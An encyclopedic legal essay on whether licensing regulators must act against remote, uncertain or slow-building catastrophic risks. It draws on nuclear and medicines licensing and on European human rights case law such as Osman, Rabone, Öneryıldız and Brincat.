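# Duties of regulators to prevent remote and slow-building catastrophic risks from licensed technologies

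## Licensing dangerous technologies and the sources of a duty to prevent harm

A licensing regulator is a public body that decides who may do something the law otherwise forbids. The licence usually comes with conditions, and the regulator can usually withdraw it. Governments license technologies, such as nuclear reactors and medicines, whose failure could hurt people who never agreed to the danger. Much of a regulator's daily work concerns faults that an inspector can see. It is harder to say whether the regulator must also act on a risk that is uncertain, remote and possibly catastrophic, meaning that it could kill or gravely harm people on the scale of a whole population. European judges have worked out much of their answer in cases about waste tips, factories and firearms. A newer question is whether that answer also applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at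 a given time.

### What a licensing regulator does

In Great Britain, a company needs a nuclear site licence before it starts safety-related construction of a nuclear power station. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants these licences under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, and its *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) describes the application procedure. The company sends the chief nuclear inspector a dossier that describes the installation, justifies the choice of site, shows that the company has the staff and organisation to run it safely, and covers emergencies, waste and decommissioning. ONR staff assess the dossier, consult the relevant environment agency and recommend whether to grant the licence. The chief inspector then decides. A refused company may revise its dossier and apply again. Sizewell C, a power station in Suffolk, obtained its licence almost two years after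 ONR raised concerns about the original application, according to Utility Week's *Sizewell C granted nuclear site licence at second time of asking*.

ONR typically attaches 36 standard conditions to a licence, most of which set a goal and leave the method to the company. The licence alone does not allow the company to switch the reactor on, because ONR also sets hold points, stages that the company may not pass without further permission. These typically include the first structural concrete for a building that matters to nuclear safety, the arrival of fuel on the site, and the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Site inspectors check compliance throughout. The licence runs indefinitely, but ONR may vary its conditions or revoke it. The licensee usually starts the revocation process, more often because the site's working life is ending than because ONR is punishing it.

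Medicines go through much the same sequence. A manufacturer submits laboratory and clinical trial results, and a medicines agency weighs the benefits against the side effects, authorises the drug for particular uses and requires warnings. The agency then collects reports of side effects and can narrow, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. These later stages matter because a trial with a few thousand patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one patient in a hundred thousand.

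Under both systems, the company is primarily responsible for safety. A nuclear operator must protect its workers and the public as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator's duty to the public is a separate matter.

### Low probability, scientific uncertainty and delay

Low probability, scientific uncertainty, and a long delay before harm are distinct, though people who discuss remote risks often conflate them. A meltdown at a modern reactor is improbable, but engineers understand the physics well and the harm could begin the same day. Scientists know that asbestos causes disease, but the disease may take decades to appear. With a new drug, the uncertainty is scientific, since nobody yet knows how often a given side effect will occur, and it may prove common. Anyone who uses "remote risk" in an argument needs to say whether it means a low or unknown probability of harm or harm that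 lies years away.

A regulator's failures are hard to detect when accidents are unlikely. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the chance of a severe accident at a plant to 1 in 100,000 a year, while a lax one lets it rise to 1 in 10,000. Over forty years, the chance of an accident is about 0.04% with the strict regulator and 0.4% with the lax one. Either way, the plant will almost certainly close without an accident, so nobody can tell from its record whether its regulator was strict or lax. The cost of a precaution, by contrast, is certain and immediate, which makes it easy to defend inaction as a reasonable choice of priorities.

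A regulator's duty to act often depends on what it knew or ought to have known, so when experts disagree about whether a danger exists, the regulator can argue that it did not know. The effect of scientific doubt also depends largely on the stage of the licence. Before a licence is granted, doubt counts against the applicant, who has to satisfy the regulator that the installation will be safe. Once the company has a licence and has invested in reliance on it, the regulator may have to justify any interference, and doubt then helps the company. Hold points reduce this advantage because the licensee must make its case again at each one.

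The precautionary principle, the best-known legal response to uncertainty, holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. Governments endorsed a version of it in the Rio Declaration of 1992. The principle does not settle how much evidence of danger a regulator needs before it acts, or how costly a measure it must take. It also offers little help with a risk that scientists understand well but consider improbable.

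Delay mainly weakens the evidence. Ismayilova (2026), in *From Proving Harm to Reviewing Risk*, notes that environmental damage often becomes visible only after years of poor monitoring or weak enforcement, and that public authorities hold most of the relevant data, rather than the affected residents. Her main example is *Addonizio and Others v Italy* (2026), a European Court of Human Rights judgment about a landfill in the Campania region. During a waste emergency, the Italian authorities had authorised the landfill on land long known for landslides and unstable ground. Investigators later found leaking waste water and contaminated groundwater. The judges could not determine how far the pollution had affected the residents' lives or health, but they found against Italy because the pollution and safety risks had endangered the residents' health. If the judges had not considered the risk and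 how the authorities had handled it, the residents might well have lost for lack of proof. Harm that appears after a long delay can also have several causes that are hard to separate. The legal scholar Stoyanova (2024), writing about climate change litigation, notes that other systemic harms make it similarly difficult to link particular causes to particular effects.

### A power to act and a duty to act

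The Nuclear Installations Act gives ONR both duties, which it must carry out, and powers, which it may choose to use. ONR must consult the environment agency before it grants a licence, but it can choose whether to make the applicant notify other public bodies, such as local councils and the emergency services. It must attach the conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety, but under the Act's provisions on *Nuclear site licences*, the authority "may at any time vary or revoke any condition" of this kind. Revoking the whole licence is also discretionary. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, a commentary from the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, describes ONR as having broad discretion over whether to grant a licence and on what terms.

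Regulators have considerable discretion even in carrying out their duties. ONR must attach the conditions that *it considers* necessary or desirable, so a campaigner who wants a stricter condition would probably have to show that no reasonable regulator could have thought it unnecessary, not just that it would make the plant safer. A power to withdraw a licence is not a legal duty to withdraw it unless some rule makes it one. After a disaster, critics tend to argue that the regulator should have withdrawn the licence because it could have, and this may be right as a moral judgement.

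### Where a duty can come from

The most obvious source of a duty to prevent harm is the licensing statute. Parliament can write "must" instead of "may" and specify the event that obliges the regulator to act. Legislatures often hesitate to do so for dangers they cannot describe in advance, which is one reason statutes give regulators broad discretion. Duties to study a danger are easier to write than duties to stop it. The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment, for instance, requires authorities to have a project's significant environmental effects assessed before they authorise it.

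In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, which means staying within its powers, following a fair procedure and reaching a decision that a reasonable body could reach. The judges do not ask whether they would have made the same decision. A court can order a regulator to perform a duty that it has ignored. If the regulator has instead misused a discretion, the court will normally send the decision back, and the regulator may then reach the same result for better reasons. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells applicants that a company that fails to get a nuclear site licence has no statutory right of appeal but may seek judicial review. Under English law, neighbours who think ONR should have refused a licence can also go to court if they have a sufficient interest in the matter.

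In an action for damages, a person who has already been injured sues the regulator for compensation. She must normally prove that the regulator owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused her injury. National courts differ widely on when a regulator owes such a duty. The prospect of paying damages may make a regulator more careful, but the action itself is no use against a catastrophe that has not happened yet. After a large enough catastrophe, there may be no functioning court to hear the claim or solvent state to pay it.

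Some constitutions oblige the state to protect its people or their surroundings. Article 24 of the Greek Constitution makes environmental protection a duty of the state and calls for preventive measures. Greece's Supreme Administrative Court found that a building development endangered a wetland habitat protected by the article. A constitutional duty ranks above ordinary statutes, so it can apply where the legislature has given the regulator a power but no duty to use it, or has passed no licensing law. However, constitutional duties are vague and seldom specify what an inspector must do.

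The last source is the human rights treaty, in which a state accepts obligations towards the people under its authority. Europe's most developed body of such law is based on a single treaty.

### The European Convention on Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights dates from 1950 and binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints from individuals who have first tried the remedies available in their own countries. Its judgments bind the state concerned. The Convention contains no right to a healthy environment, yet the Council of Europe counts almost 400 environmental cases at the Court, most of which have had to rely on rights written for other purposes.

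Two of those rights matter most for dangerous technologies. Article 2 begins, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." Article 8 protects private and family life and the home, which the European Court of Human Rights has interpreted to cover pollution that endangers people's health. Which article applies depends on how grave the danger is. Article 2 can apply even when nobody has died, if the risk to life was serious enough. Where the applicants have not shown a lethal risk, the Court may turn to Article 8, as it did in *Brincat and Others v Malta* (2014) for ship-repair workers who had breathed asbestos but had not developed a life-threatening disease. The Court's *Guide on case-law of the Convention* (2025), which covers environmental cases, describes this as the general approach to dangerous activities.

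Both articles create positive obligations, which are duties to take steps to protect people in addition to the duty not to harm them. The Convention binds states, not companies, so nobody can sue a reactor operator or a drug manufacturer in Strasbourg, but an applicant can complain that the state failed to regulate the company properly, as the Council of Europe's *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC* explains. According to *Asserting the right to life in the context of industry*, a state that has the power and ability to regulate every activity within its jurisdiction may bear indirect responsibility for all of them. A licensing regulator exercises that power on the state's behalf. If it approves a dangerous plant without proper scrutiny or ignores its own inspectors, the state has failed, even if a statute makes the regulator independent of ministers. In *L.F. and Others v Italy*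 (2025), for instance, the applicants relied on both articles and complained of decades of weak regulation, poor enforcement and official inertia despite a known hazard, according to Strasbourg Observers (2025), a blog about the Court.

A state that authorises a dangerous activity must use rules and sufficient control to reduce the risk to a "reasonable minimum", in the words of the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a summary by the Court's registry that does not bind the judges. When harm still occurs, the state has breached Article 2 only if its rules or control were insufficient. One person's negligence or a chain of unlucky events is not enough to put the state in breach.

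### The framework duty and the operational duty

The positive obligation under Article 2 has two parts. The framework duty requires the state to have and enforce rules that protect the public from a dangerous activity. For hazardous industry, those rules must cover licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, and must require the people concerned to take practical precautions. The operational duty requires the authorities to take specific protective steps once they know, or ought to know, of a particular danger to life. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998) the Court tied this duty to a "real and immediate risk", a test it developed for threats from criminals.

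For a nuclear plant, the framework duty requires a law that forbids unlicensed reactors and a regulator with the competence and powers to inspect them. This duty exists as soon as the state allows reactors, whether or not anyone has found a fault. If an inspector discovers that the emergency cooling at one plant has failed, the operational duty may require the authorities to shut that plant. A danger that is twenty years away, or that scientists still dispute, will rarely look immediate, so a person who wants the state to act on it has better prospects under the framework duty than under the operational duty.

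A state does not discharge that duty just by having rules. In *Traskunova v Russia* (2022), a woman died while taking part in trials of a new schizophrenia drug. The Court found that the authorities had applied the rules deficiently and had not secured her informed consent, and it held Russia responsible for failing to protect her life. In medical cases, though, the Court also requires that the defect worked to the particular patient's detriment, and it does not condemn a regulatory system in the abstract. That requirement suits a death that has already happened but is awkward to apply to a catastrophe that the rules are supposed to prevent.

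States may also choose how to meet their obligation, a discretion the Court calls their margin of appreciation. The margin is wide in difficult social and technical fields, and a state that has neglected one measure in its own law may still meet its obligation in another way. In *Hristozov and Others v Bulgaria* (2012), terminally ill cancer patients complained that they could not get an unauthorised experimental drug. The Court held that Article 2 does not require states to regulate access to such drugs in any particular way. The margin narrows as the threat to the right grows more serious, and the Council of Europe expects this to matter for AI systems that present serious risks to human rights. These principles conflict when a technology is both technically difficult and possibly catastrophic, because the difficulty favours wide discretion and the danger favours strict scrutiny.

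### Trigger, content and enforcement

Whatever its source, a regulator's duty has to answer three questions.

- **What triggers it?** The trigger may be an application, the dangerous nature of the activity, or knowledge of a particular threat. If the duty waits for firm knowledge, it may arrive too late for a risk that scientists cannot yet measure.
- **What does it require?** The regulator may have to commission a study, add a condition, inspect more often, or refuse or withdraw the licence. A duty to study a danger is much easier to meet than a duty to remove it.
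- **Who can enforce it?** A duty may be clear and still have no claimant. In *Addonizio* the Court let the residents of the municipality with the landfill bring their complaint, and they won. It turned away the applicants who lived elsewhere, because they had not shown a sufficient connection with the harm.

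## The test of a real and immediate risk to life

The operational duty comes from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). In 1986 the headmaster of a London school noticed that a teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, had grown attached to a pupil named Ahmet Osman. Paget-Lewis gave Ahmet money and presents and took photographs of him. He saw Ahmet's friend Leslie Green as a rival and followed him home. Obscene graffiti about the two boys appeared around the school, and somebody stole their files from its office. In April 1987 Paget-Lewis changed his surname to Osman. By early May the headmaster had told the police about most of this.

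Over the rest of that year someone threw a brick through the Osmans' window, burst their car's tyres, smashed its windscreen and jammed their front door lock with superglue. In December Paget-Lewis's car hit a van carrying Leslie, and Paget-Lewis told the van's driver that in a few months he would be "doing life". Police went to arrest him on suspicion of criminal damage, but he was not there. They did little more to trace him than enter his name in the national police computer. On 7 March 1988 he shot Ahmet's father dead with a stolen shotgun and wounded Ahmet. He then drove to the deputy headmaster's home, wounded him and killed his son. When the police caught him, he asked why they had not stopped him sooner, since he had given them all the warning signs.

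After the English courts rejected their negligence claim against the police, the family complained in Strasbourg. The British government accepted that Article 2 could oblige the police to protect someone from a criminal, but only if they had assumed responsibility for that person's safety and then failed through gross dereliction or wilful disregard of duty. The Court thought this standard too rigid for a right as basic as the right to life and set out its own in paragraph 116 of the judgment. An applicant must show that the authorities knew, or ought to have known at the time, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person or persons from someone else's criminal acts. The applicant must also show that the authorities failed to take measures within their powers which, judged reasonably, might have been expected to avoid that risk. The duty must not place an impossible or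 disproportionate burden on the authorities.

The Osmans lost on this test because the Court could find no decisive stage at which the police should have realised that Paget-Lewis might kill one of them. A psychiatrist had examined him three times and had not found him mentally ill. The attacks on the house did not threaten anyone's life, and no evidence tied him to them. His threats seemed to concern the deputy headmaster or Leslie Green.

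### What the authorities knew or ought to have known

Courts look at the facts as they stood before the death, which can exclude much of the evidence. *A deadly breach* (Burns, 2007) describes how Daniel Brougham murdered Giles Van Colle, whose optical practice had employed him, shortly before Brougham's trial for stealing from the business. In the weeks before the murder, Brougham had tried to bribe witnesses and had made two menacing telephone calls to Van Colle. There had also been three fires. In *Chief Constable of The Hertfordshire Police v Van Colle*, decided by the House of Lords in 2008, Lord Bingham disregarded the fire that damaged Van Colle's car, because nobody had told the detective about it, and gave no weight to what the murder inquiry later found out about the other two. The detective himself accepted that he should have looked into those two fires, and a disciplinary panel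 held that he should have arrested Brougham for interfering with witnesses. Lord Bingham thought it unrealistic to expect a minor theft to be investigated like a murder. The police won, and the parents' complaint to the European Court of Human Rights failed in 2012.

Lord Phillips, another of the judges in the House of Lords, pointed out that "ought to have known" is ambiguous. It may mean that the authorities should have recognised the danger from the information they had, or that they would have obtained more information if they had done their job diligently. He thought the Strasbourg judges had meant the first, though the choice did not affect the outcome of the case. The difference matters greatly for a regulator. Suppose a manufacturer holds records of dangerous faults and the regulator never asks for them. The regulator has a defence on the first reading, because the information was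 not in its files, but on the second it is at fault for failing to ask.

### A real risk

The House of Lords decision in *Officer L* is the usual authority for the view that the test is hard to meet. An inquiry into the killing of Robert Hamill, a Catholic man, in Northern Ireland wanted to question police officers who had served there, and some of them asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals. The police knew of no specific threat to them. According to the New Law Journal's law report, *In re Officer L* (2007), Lord Carswell said that the threshold is high and does not vary with the kind of act the authorities are considering. A real risk must be objectively well founded. A witness's fear is only evidence of it, and a risk can exist even if the person in danger feels no fear. The inquiry had therefore been right to ask whether giving evidence by name would materially increase the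 danger to each officer.

The lower courts in *Van Colle* had tried to relax the threshold, reasoning that the state had exposed Van Colle to danger by making him a prosecution witness and so owed him protection against a lesser risk. The Law Lords rejected this, accepting only that his being a witness was relevant to how likely Brougham was to attack him. The neighbours of a licensed plant would want to make much the same argument, since the state has permitted the thing that endangers them. After *Van Colle*, that argument does not lower the Osman threshold in English law. In Strasbourg they might do better relying on a different duty, such as the special duty of diligence that the Court applied to firearms in *Kotilainen and Others v Finland* (2020).

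Neither *Osman* nor *Officer L* puts a number on a real risk. The British courts have come closest to doing so in *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Foundation Trust*, a 2012 UK Supreme Court decision. Melanie Rabone, 24, was in hospital with a depressive illness. She had attempted suicide shortly before her admission, according to Russell-Cooke's *Supreme Court rules that hospitals must take appropriate steps* (2012). Legal Action Group's *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Foundation Trust* reports that she was a voluntary patient, but staff had noted that they should consider detaining her if she tried to leave. On 19 April 2005 a doctor let her go home for two days, and she hanged herself the next day.

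Expert evidence put Melanie Rabone's risk of suicide at about 5% on 19 April, after she had left the hospital, 10% on 20 April and 20% on 21 April. The hospital trust admitted negligence but denied that the risk had been real and immediate. The Supreme Court found against the trust, although she had been more likely than not to survive the leave. The judges defined a real risk as one that is more than remote or fanciful, according to a summary by the law firm Bevan Brittan (2012). Lord Dyson, who gave the leading judgment, considered the risk substantial enough to meet that definition from the day she left, when it was about 5%.

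This sits a little awkwardly with Lord Carswell's high threshold, which the Supreme Court did not abandon. The most likely explanation is that the threshold is strict mostly about the evidence it requires. The officers in the Hamill inquiry could point only to a general threat from dissident groups. Melanie Rabone had a diagnosis, a recent suicide attempt and psychiatrists who could say when the danger would be greatest. The hospital had also taken charge of her care and could have stopped her leaving, which helped persuade the judges that it owed her an operational duty. JUSTICE's *Rabone & Anor v Pennine Care NHS Foundation* notes that earlier cases had recognised that duty towards prisoners and detained psychiatric patients.

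Melanie Rabone's 5% risk on the first day was still enormous by the standards of industrial safety. A common benchmark for existing nuclear reactors is a chance of severe core damage of about 1 in 10,000 a year, and her risk in a single day was 500 times that. Under *Rabone*, a danger need not be probable, but the case gives little help to someone who complains of a danger that engineers measure in chances per ten thousand.

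### An immediate risk

Lawyers in the United Kingdom define an immediate risk as one that is "present and continuing", which is looser than the ordinary sense of a danger that will strike at any moment. The phrase comes from a Northern Irish judge, Weatherup J, in 2004. Lord Carswell approved it in *Officer L*, and Lord Dyson adopted it in *Rabone*, explaining that it refers to a risk that exists at the time of the alleged breach rather than one that will arise later.

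The danger must exist now, even if death would come later. Melanie Rabone was at risk throughout her leave, although the experts thought the risk would be greatest on the third day. This distinction could matter for slow hazards. A worker who breathes asbestos dust today arguably faces a present and continuing risk, even if the disease will take thirty years to appear. A town does not yet face such a risk just because a company may one day build a chemical works nearby. However, the British cases concerned danger over days or weeks, and applying them to danger over decades would extend them considerably.

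Domestic violence cases have challenged this part of the test the most, because an abuser may threaten his family for years and then kill without a new warning. In *Talpis v Italy* (2017) and *Volodina v Russia* (2019), chambers of the European Court of Human Rights held that judges must assess a real and immediate threat in the particular context of domestic violence, including its tendency to recur. Strasbourg Observers (2019) reported that some commentators took *Talpis* as an indirect challenge to the Osman test. One judge of the Court objected in a separate opinion to requiring any proof of immediacy in such cases.

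The Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation, considered the question in *Kurt v Austria* (2021). The father had been convicted of causing bodily harm and making threats, according to LSE's *Kurt v Austria*. In May 2012 his wife told the police that he had beaten her, and they barred him from the family home but not from the children's school. Three days later he went to the school and shot his eight-year-old son.

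In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights kept the word "immediate" but accepted that domestic violence often comes in cycles that grow more frequent and dangerous, so authorities cannot treat each attack as a separate incident. The Court also held that the operational duty includes assessing the risk, and that the assessment must be autonomous, proactive and comprehensive. "Autonomous" means that the police do not rely only on the victim's own view of the danger. This comes close to the wider meaning of "ought to have known" that Lord Phillips had doubted, because police who make no inquiries can no longer plead ignorance.

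Austria nevertheless won. The majority thought that the police had assessed the risk properly and that nothing they knew had pointed to the murder of a child at school. The vote was ten to seven, which Weinberger (2021), in *Kurt v Austria*, calls highly divisive. A regulator's closest equivalent to an escalating pattern is probably a run of worsening near misses at one plant. *Kurt* would support an argument that the regulator must consider those incidents together. But the judgment rests on what the authorities should understand about domestic violence, and a court might decline to apply it to industry.

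### People whom nobody can name in advance

Paragraph 116 refers to an identified individual or individuals, which fits a case where a stalker has one victim in mind. But most victims of a dangerous technology will be people who happen to be nearby. The European Court first considered a random victim in *Mastromatteo v Italy* (2002). A gang fleeing a bank robbery near Milan tried to seize a young man's car and shot him dead. Some of the robbers were serving prison sentences for violent crimes. One had failed to return from prison leave, and another was on day release.

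No Italian official could have known that these men would meet this driver, but the Court did not dismiss the father's complaint on that ground. It held that the state had a duty to protect society in general from prisoners who might be violent. It found that Italy's system of prison leave had adequate safeguards, noting that few prisoners absconded or committed crimes while they were out. It also found that the judges who released these men had not been careless, because nothing in the men's files had suggested that their release would endanger anyone's life. Under this reasoning, the authorities need not have been able to identify the victim in advance, but they must have had some warning about the source of the danger.

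In *Tagayeva and Others v Russia* (2017), the Russian authorities had learned at least several days in advance that militants planned to attack a school or similar institution in the region on or around 1 September 2004, the first day of the school year. On that day militants seized a school in Beslan and took more than 1,100 hostages. More than 330 people died. The Court held that the intelligence had revealed a real and immediate risk to the people who would be attending the celebrations, many of them children. It found that Russia had breached Article 2 because officials had not done enough to stop the militants from gathering and travelling, had not strengthened security at the school, and had not warned the school or the public.

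*Tagayeva* stretches the idea of an identified person a long way. The authorities did not know which school the militants would attack, let alone which children would be inside, but they did know the approximate place, the date and the type of target. Those facts defined a group much smaller than a country's population. It would be bold to read the judgment as covering everyone who might one day suffer from a licensed product.

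### Reasonable measures

Once the authorities know of a real and immediate risk, they have to do what is reasonable to avoid it, but they do not have to succeed. Lord Carswell said in *Officer L* that reasonableness depends on the circumstances, including how easy the precautions are and what resources the authorities have. Some precautions need few resources. In *Van Colle*, Lord Brown cited a newspaper report that the police had warned over a thousand people in a single year of plots to murder them. These are called "Osman warnings".

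It is less clear how effective a measure must be before failing to take it counts as a breach. Under paragraph 116, it need only be one that *might* have been expected to avoid the risk. But a few paragraphs later, the Strasbourg judges counted it against the Osmans that searching Paget-Lewis's home or detaining him in a psychiatric hospital would not necessarily have stopped him. In the House of Lords, Lord Brown read the Convention cases as generally requiring only the loss of a substantial chance of survival. That is easier to prove than causation in an English negligence claim, where the claimant must show that proper care would probably have prevented the harm.

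A regulator can seldom argue that it had no suitable measure available. It can usually inspect, impose a condition or suspend a licence, and these powers are far more direct than anything the police could have used against Paget-Lewis before he committed a serious crime. But if its statute gives it no power over a danger, such as one from a new product, its inaction does not breach the operational duty as *Osman* defines it, and any complaint has to be about the gap in the law.

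### Why the judges made the test strict

The Strasbourg judges gave their reasons for this test in *Osman*. Human conduct is unpredictable, and a police force with limited staff has to choose which threats to pursue. If every alleged risk to life created a duty to act, the police would owe more protection than they could provide. Suspects also have rights, so the police could not lawfully arrest Paget-Lewis on a hunch, and the Court said nobody could criticise them for giving weight to the presumption of innocence.

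Hindsight is a further reason for caution. After a murder, each warning sign seems to have pointed to the killing, and the many similar cases that ended harmlessly are overlooked. Lord Brown also worried that if the police had to pay damages for doing too little about a threat, but never for doing too much, they would tend to overreact, at the expense of the person they arrested and of their other work. He gave this as a reason for not allowing an ordinary negligence claim in a companion case about a man named Smith, and thought Strasbourg had drawn the Osman test so narrowly because it shared such concerns. Lord Phillips likewise regarded the test as much more stringent than the duty of care in negligence.

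Only some of this applies to a licensing regulator. Like the police, it has limited staff, and hindsight can make a missed fault look obvious. But a company applying for a licence has no presumption of innocence, and a refusal costs it money, whereas a wrongful arrest deprives a suspect of liberty. A regulator can also question the applicant, who must answer, while the police may have to guess what a stranger intends. These differences are a reason for caution in applying a test designed for police to a body that controls the danger from the start, though they shrink once the company holds its licence.

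### Slow, diffuse and very large dangers

Slow-building and improbable risks face difficulties under different parts of the test. For example, some toxicologists may suspect that a licensed pesticide causes cancer after twenty years of exposure. A claimant could call the risk present and continuing because the exposure is happening now, and the regulator has the power to suspend the product. She would mainly struggle to show that the risk is objectively well founded while experts still disagree, and that the regulator therefore ought to have known of it. If the residues reach everyone through their food, she would also find it hard to define the people in danger as narrowly as the Court did in *Tagayeva*.

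Suppose a claim concerns an ageing reactor whose faults engineers understand well. The regulator knows of the danger from the safety reports and can identify the people at risk by how close they live to the reactor. The claim would probably still fail, because a small annual chance of a meltdown looks remote, however carefully engineers have calculated it. A claim about a danger that is slow, scientifically disputed and spread over a whole country could fail on knowledge, reality, immediacy and identity at once. For climate change, the Court has used a related test of "real and imminent" risk to decide whether Article 2 applies at all, in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024).

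None of the elements in paragraph 116 refers to the number of people who might die. Melanie Rabone's risk on her first day at home amounted to an expected loss of 0.05 lives. A plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people has an expected loss of 100 lives a year, or 2,000 times as many. Yet a court that followed *Rabone* could easily hold her risk real and the plant's remote. *Tagayeva* does not resolve the problem, because the intelligence there was specific enough to meet the test even if the militants had threatened only a handful of children. The size of a possible disaster can still affect what precautions are reasonable, since a court that weighs the burden of precautions against the danger will expect more effort when more lives are at stake. But the court reaches that question only after finding a real and immediate risk, and neither *Osman* nor *Rabone* settles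 whether a larger disaster can make up for a smaller probability in that finding.

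## The duty to regulate dangerous activities

People facing a danger that seems too remote for the Osman test may still be able to rely on the framework duty to regulate dangerous activities. The leading case is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), in which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled on an explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. The Court has since taken much the same approach to asbestos, deep-sea diving and floods. It is still debatable whether the framework duty also depends on a real and immediate risk.

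### The rubbish tip in Ümraniye

Four districts of Istanbul began tipping household waste on a hillside in Ümraniye in the early 1970s, when the nearest built-up area was about 3.5 km away. People later built homes around the tip without permission. The authorities did not move them, but taxed them and gave them public services. Maşallah Öneryıldız built a house there in 1988 and lived in it with twelve close relatives.

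In 1991 the district council asked a court to appoint experts to check whether the tip complied with new waste regulations. The experts reported on 7 May that rotting waste gives off methane, which can explode when mixed with air in a certain proportion, and that the tip had no means of preventing an explosion. Some homes stood fifty metres from the waste. Three councils, including Istanbul City Council, applied to have the report set aside but never pursued their applications. The Prime Minister's Environment Office urged the local authorities to correct the faults. In August 1992 the mayor of Ümraniye asked a court to close the tip temporarily, but the city council opposed the request.

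Ümraniye's district council eventually announced that it would allow no more dumping after 15 May 1993, but the methane exploded on 28 April. Refuse slid down the hill, buried about ten homes and killed 39 people, including nine of Öneryıldız's relatives. Experts who advised the public prosecutor assigned a quarter of the blame each to the city council, the district council and the residents. They assigned an eighth each to the environment ministry, for failing to monitor the tip, and the government, whose repeated amnesties had encouraged people to build there.

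In Strasbourg, Turkey argued that the councils had disputed the expert report and that a state need not take preventive measures against a danger that is not immediate. It said nobody could move a settlement, or a tip that had operated for more than twenty years, overnight. It also blamed Öneryıldız for choosing to live there illegally. The European Court of Human Rights thought the objections to the report looked more like a conflict of powers between authorities, or delaying tactics. It would not blame residents whose presence the state had tolerated for years. The Court agreed that it should not choose Istanbul's housing policy and that Turkey had a wide margin of appreciation. But the city could have installed a gas extraction system, which Turkish regulations already required, and the Court did not believe this would have strained the state's resources too much. Turkey had therefore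 breached Article 2.

### What the rules must govern

Under paragraph 90 of the judgment, the rules must govern the activity from licensing and setting up to supervision. They must also suit the activity's special features and the level of potential risk to life, and include procedures for finding technical faults and mistakes made by the people in charge. Because the rules must govern licensing and setting up, they cover decisions that a regulator takes before the activity has endangered anyone.

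Turkey already had safety regulations for rubbish tips, so the European Court of Human Rights also asked whether the authorities had complied with them. It found the regulatory framework defective because the tip had opened and operated in breach of the technical standards. Turkey also had no coherent system of supervision to push the people responsible to protect the public or to make the various authorities work together. By the same reasoning, a nuclear regulator that attached excellent conditions to a licence but never checked whether the operator met them would probably fail in its framework duty.

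The Court also stressed the public's right to information. Turkey could not show that it had told the residents anything that would have helped them judge the danger. The Court added that even a proper warning would not have excused the authorities without practical measures against the gas. A regulator therefore cannot deal with a known threat to life just by disclosing it and leaving residents to decide whether to move.

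After a fatal accident, Article 2 also requires an independent investigation that can lead to criminal penalties. A Turkish court gave the two mayors suspended fines worth about €9.70 for negligence in office, without deciding whether they were responsible for the deaths. The Court held that this response also breached Article 2. If officials fully realise the likely consequences of a danger and do not use their powers to avert it, the state may breach Article 2 by failing to prosecute them, even if the victims can obtain compensation.

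### Asbestos and constructive knowledge

An engineer could have measured the methane at Ümraniye at any time, but asbestos disease appears so long after exposure that the state can say nobody understood the danger at the time. Judges then have to decide what the authorities ought to have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge.

In *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), twenty-one Maltese applicants brought this problem to the European Court of Human Rights. The case concerned men who had worked at a public ship-repair yard, some of them from the 1950s or 1960s until the early 2000s. Malta first legislated against asbestos in 1987, but the law did not protect workers sufficiently, according to MaltaToday's *Legislation failed to protect workers from asbestos*, a report on a later Maltese case. The Global Health and Human Rights Database records that workers at the yard were assured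 that ventilation and fabric masks protected them.

Malta argued that it had long been unaware of the dangers, but also that anyone who worked in such a place would have been fully aware of them. The Court pointed out that these two arguments were in stark contrast. The 1987 law showed that Malta knew of the danger by then, but the Court relied on scientific research to hold that the government had known, or ought to have known, from the 1970s onwards. A state can therefore become responsible for a danger some years before its legislature reacts to it.

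Vladislava Stoyanova, in her work on positive obligations, adds a third meaning of "ought to have known" to the two that Lord Phillips distinguished. In this sense, officials ought to have known of a harm if it was scientifically foreseeable at the time, whatever they had read. She gives *Brincat* as an example. This meaning is probably the most demanding for a regulator, because the regulator cannot defend itself by showing that its files did not reveal the risk, or even that a normal inspection would have missed it. It has to follow the research on the technologies it licenses.

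Only one of the workers in the case had died of cancer caused by asbestos. Sychenko (2014), in *Occupational Health in the Jurisprudence of the European Court of Human Rights*, explains that the Court found a breach of the right to life in his case and a breach of Article 8 for those who had fallen ill. The survivors' illnesses were not life-threatening. The distinction made little difference to them, because the state's duties under the two articles largely overlap for dangerous activities. Malta had some freedom to choose its methods, but the Court considered the threat too serious for that freedom to excuse it, according to MaltaToday's *Government left shipyard workers to face asbestos risk since 1970s*.

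### Risks that science has not settled

Researchers had established by the 1970s that asbestos was dangerous, but the danger at issue in the European Court of Human Rights' *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013) was still partly in dispute. Divers who work at great depth breathe gas under pressure, and some of it dissolves in their bodies. If they return to normal pressure too quickly, the gas forms bubbles that can injure them. A decompression table sets out how slowly they must return. During the early decades of oil exploration in the Norwegian North Sea, the diving companies used their own tables, and a table that allowed a faster return could give a company a commercial advantage. Hundreds of divers later developed serious health problems, according to the Council of Europe's *Vilnes and others v. Norway*.

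The Court said that it should judge Norway by what the authorities knew at the time, and it acknowledged that research into diving was expensive, complex and slow. Even so, it held by a majority that Norway had breached Article 8 by failing to make sure that the divers received essential information about the rapid tables. According to the Court's press release, which appears in Asianajajaliitto's *Norja loukkasi oikeutta yksityis- ja perhe-elämän suojaan* (2013), a notice from the Finnish bar association, the authorities should have been very cautious because scientists had not agreed on the long-term effects of decompression sickness. Requiring the companies to disclose the risks might have helped to end the use of the fastest tables sooner.

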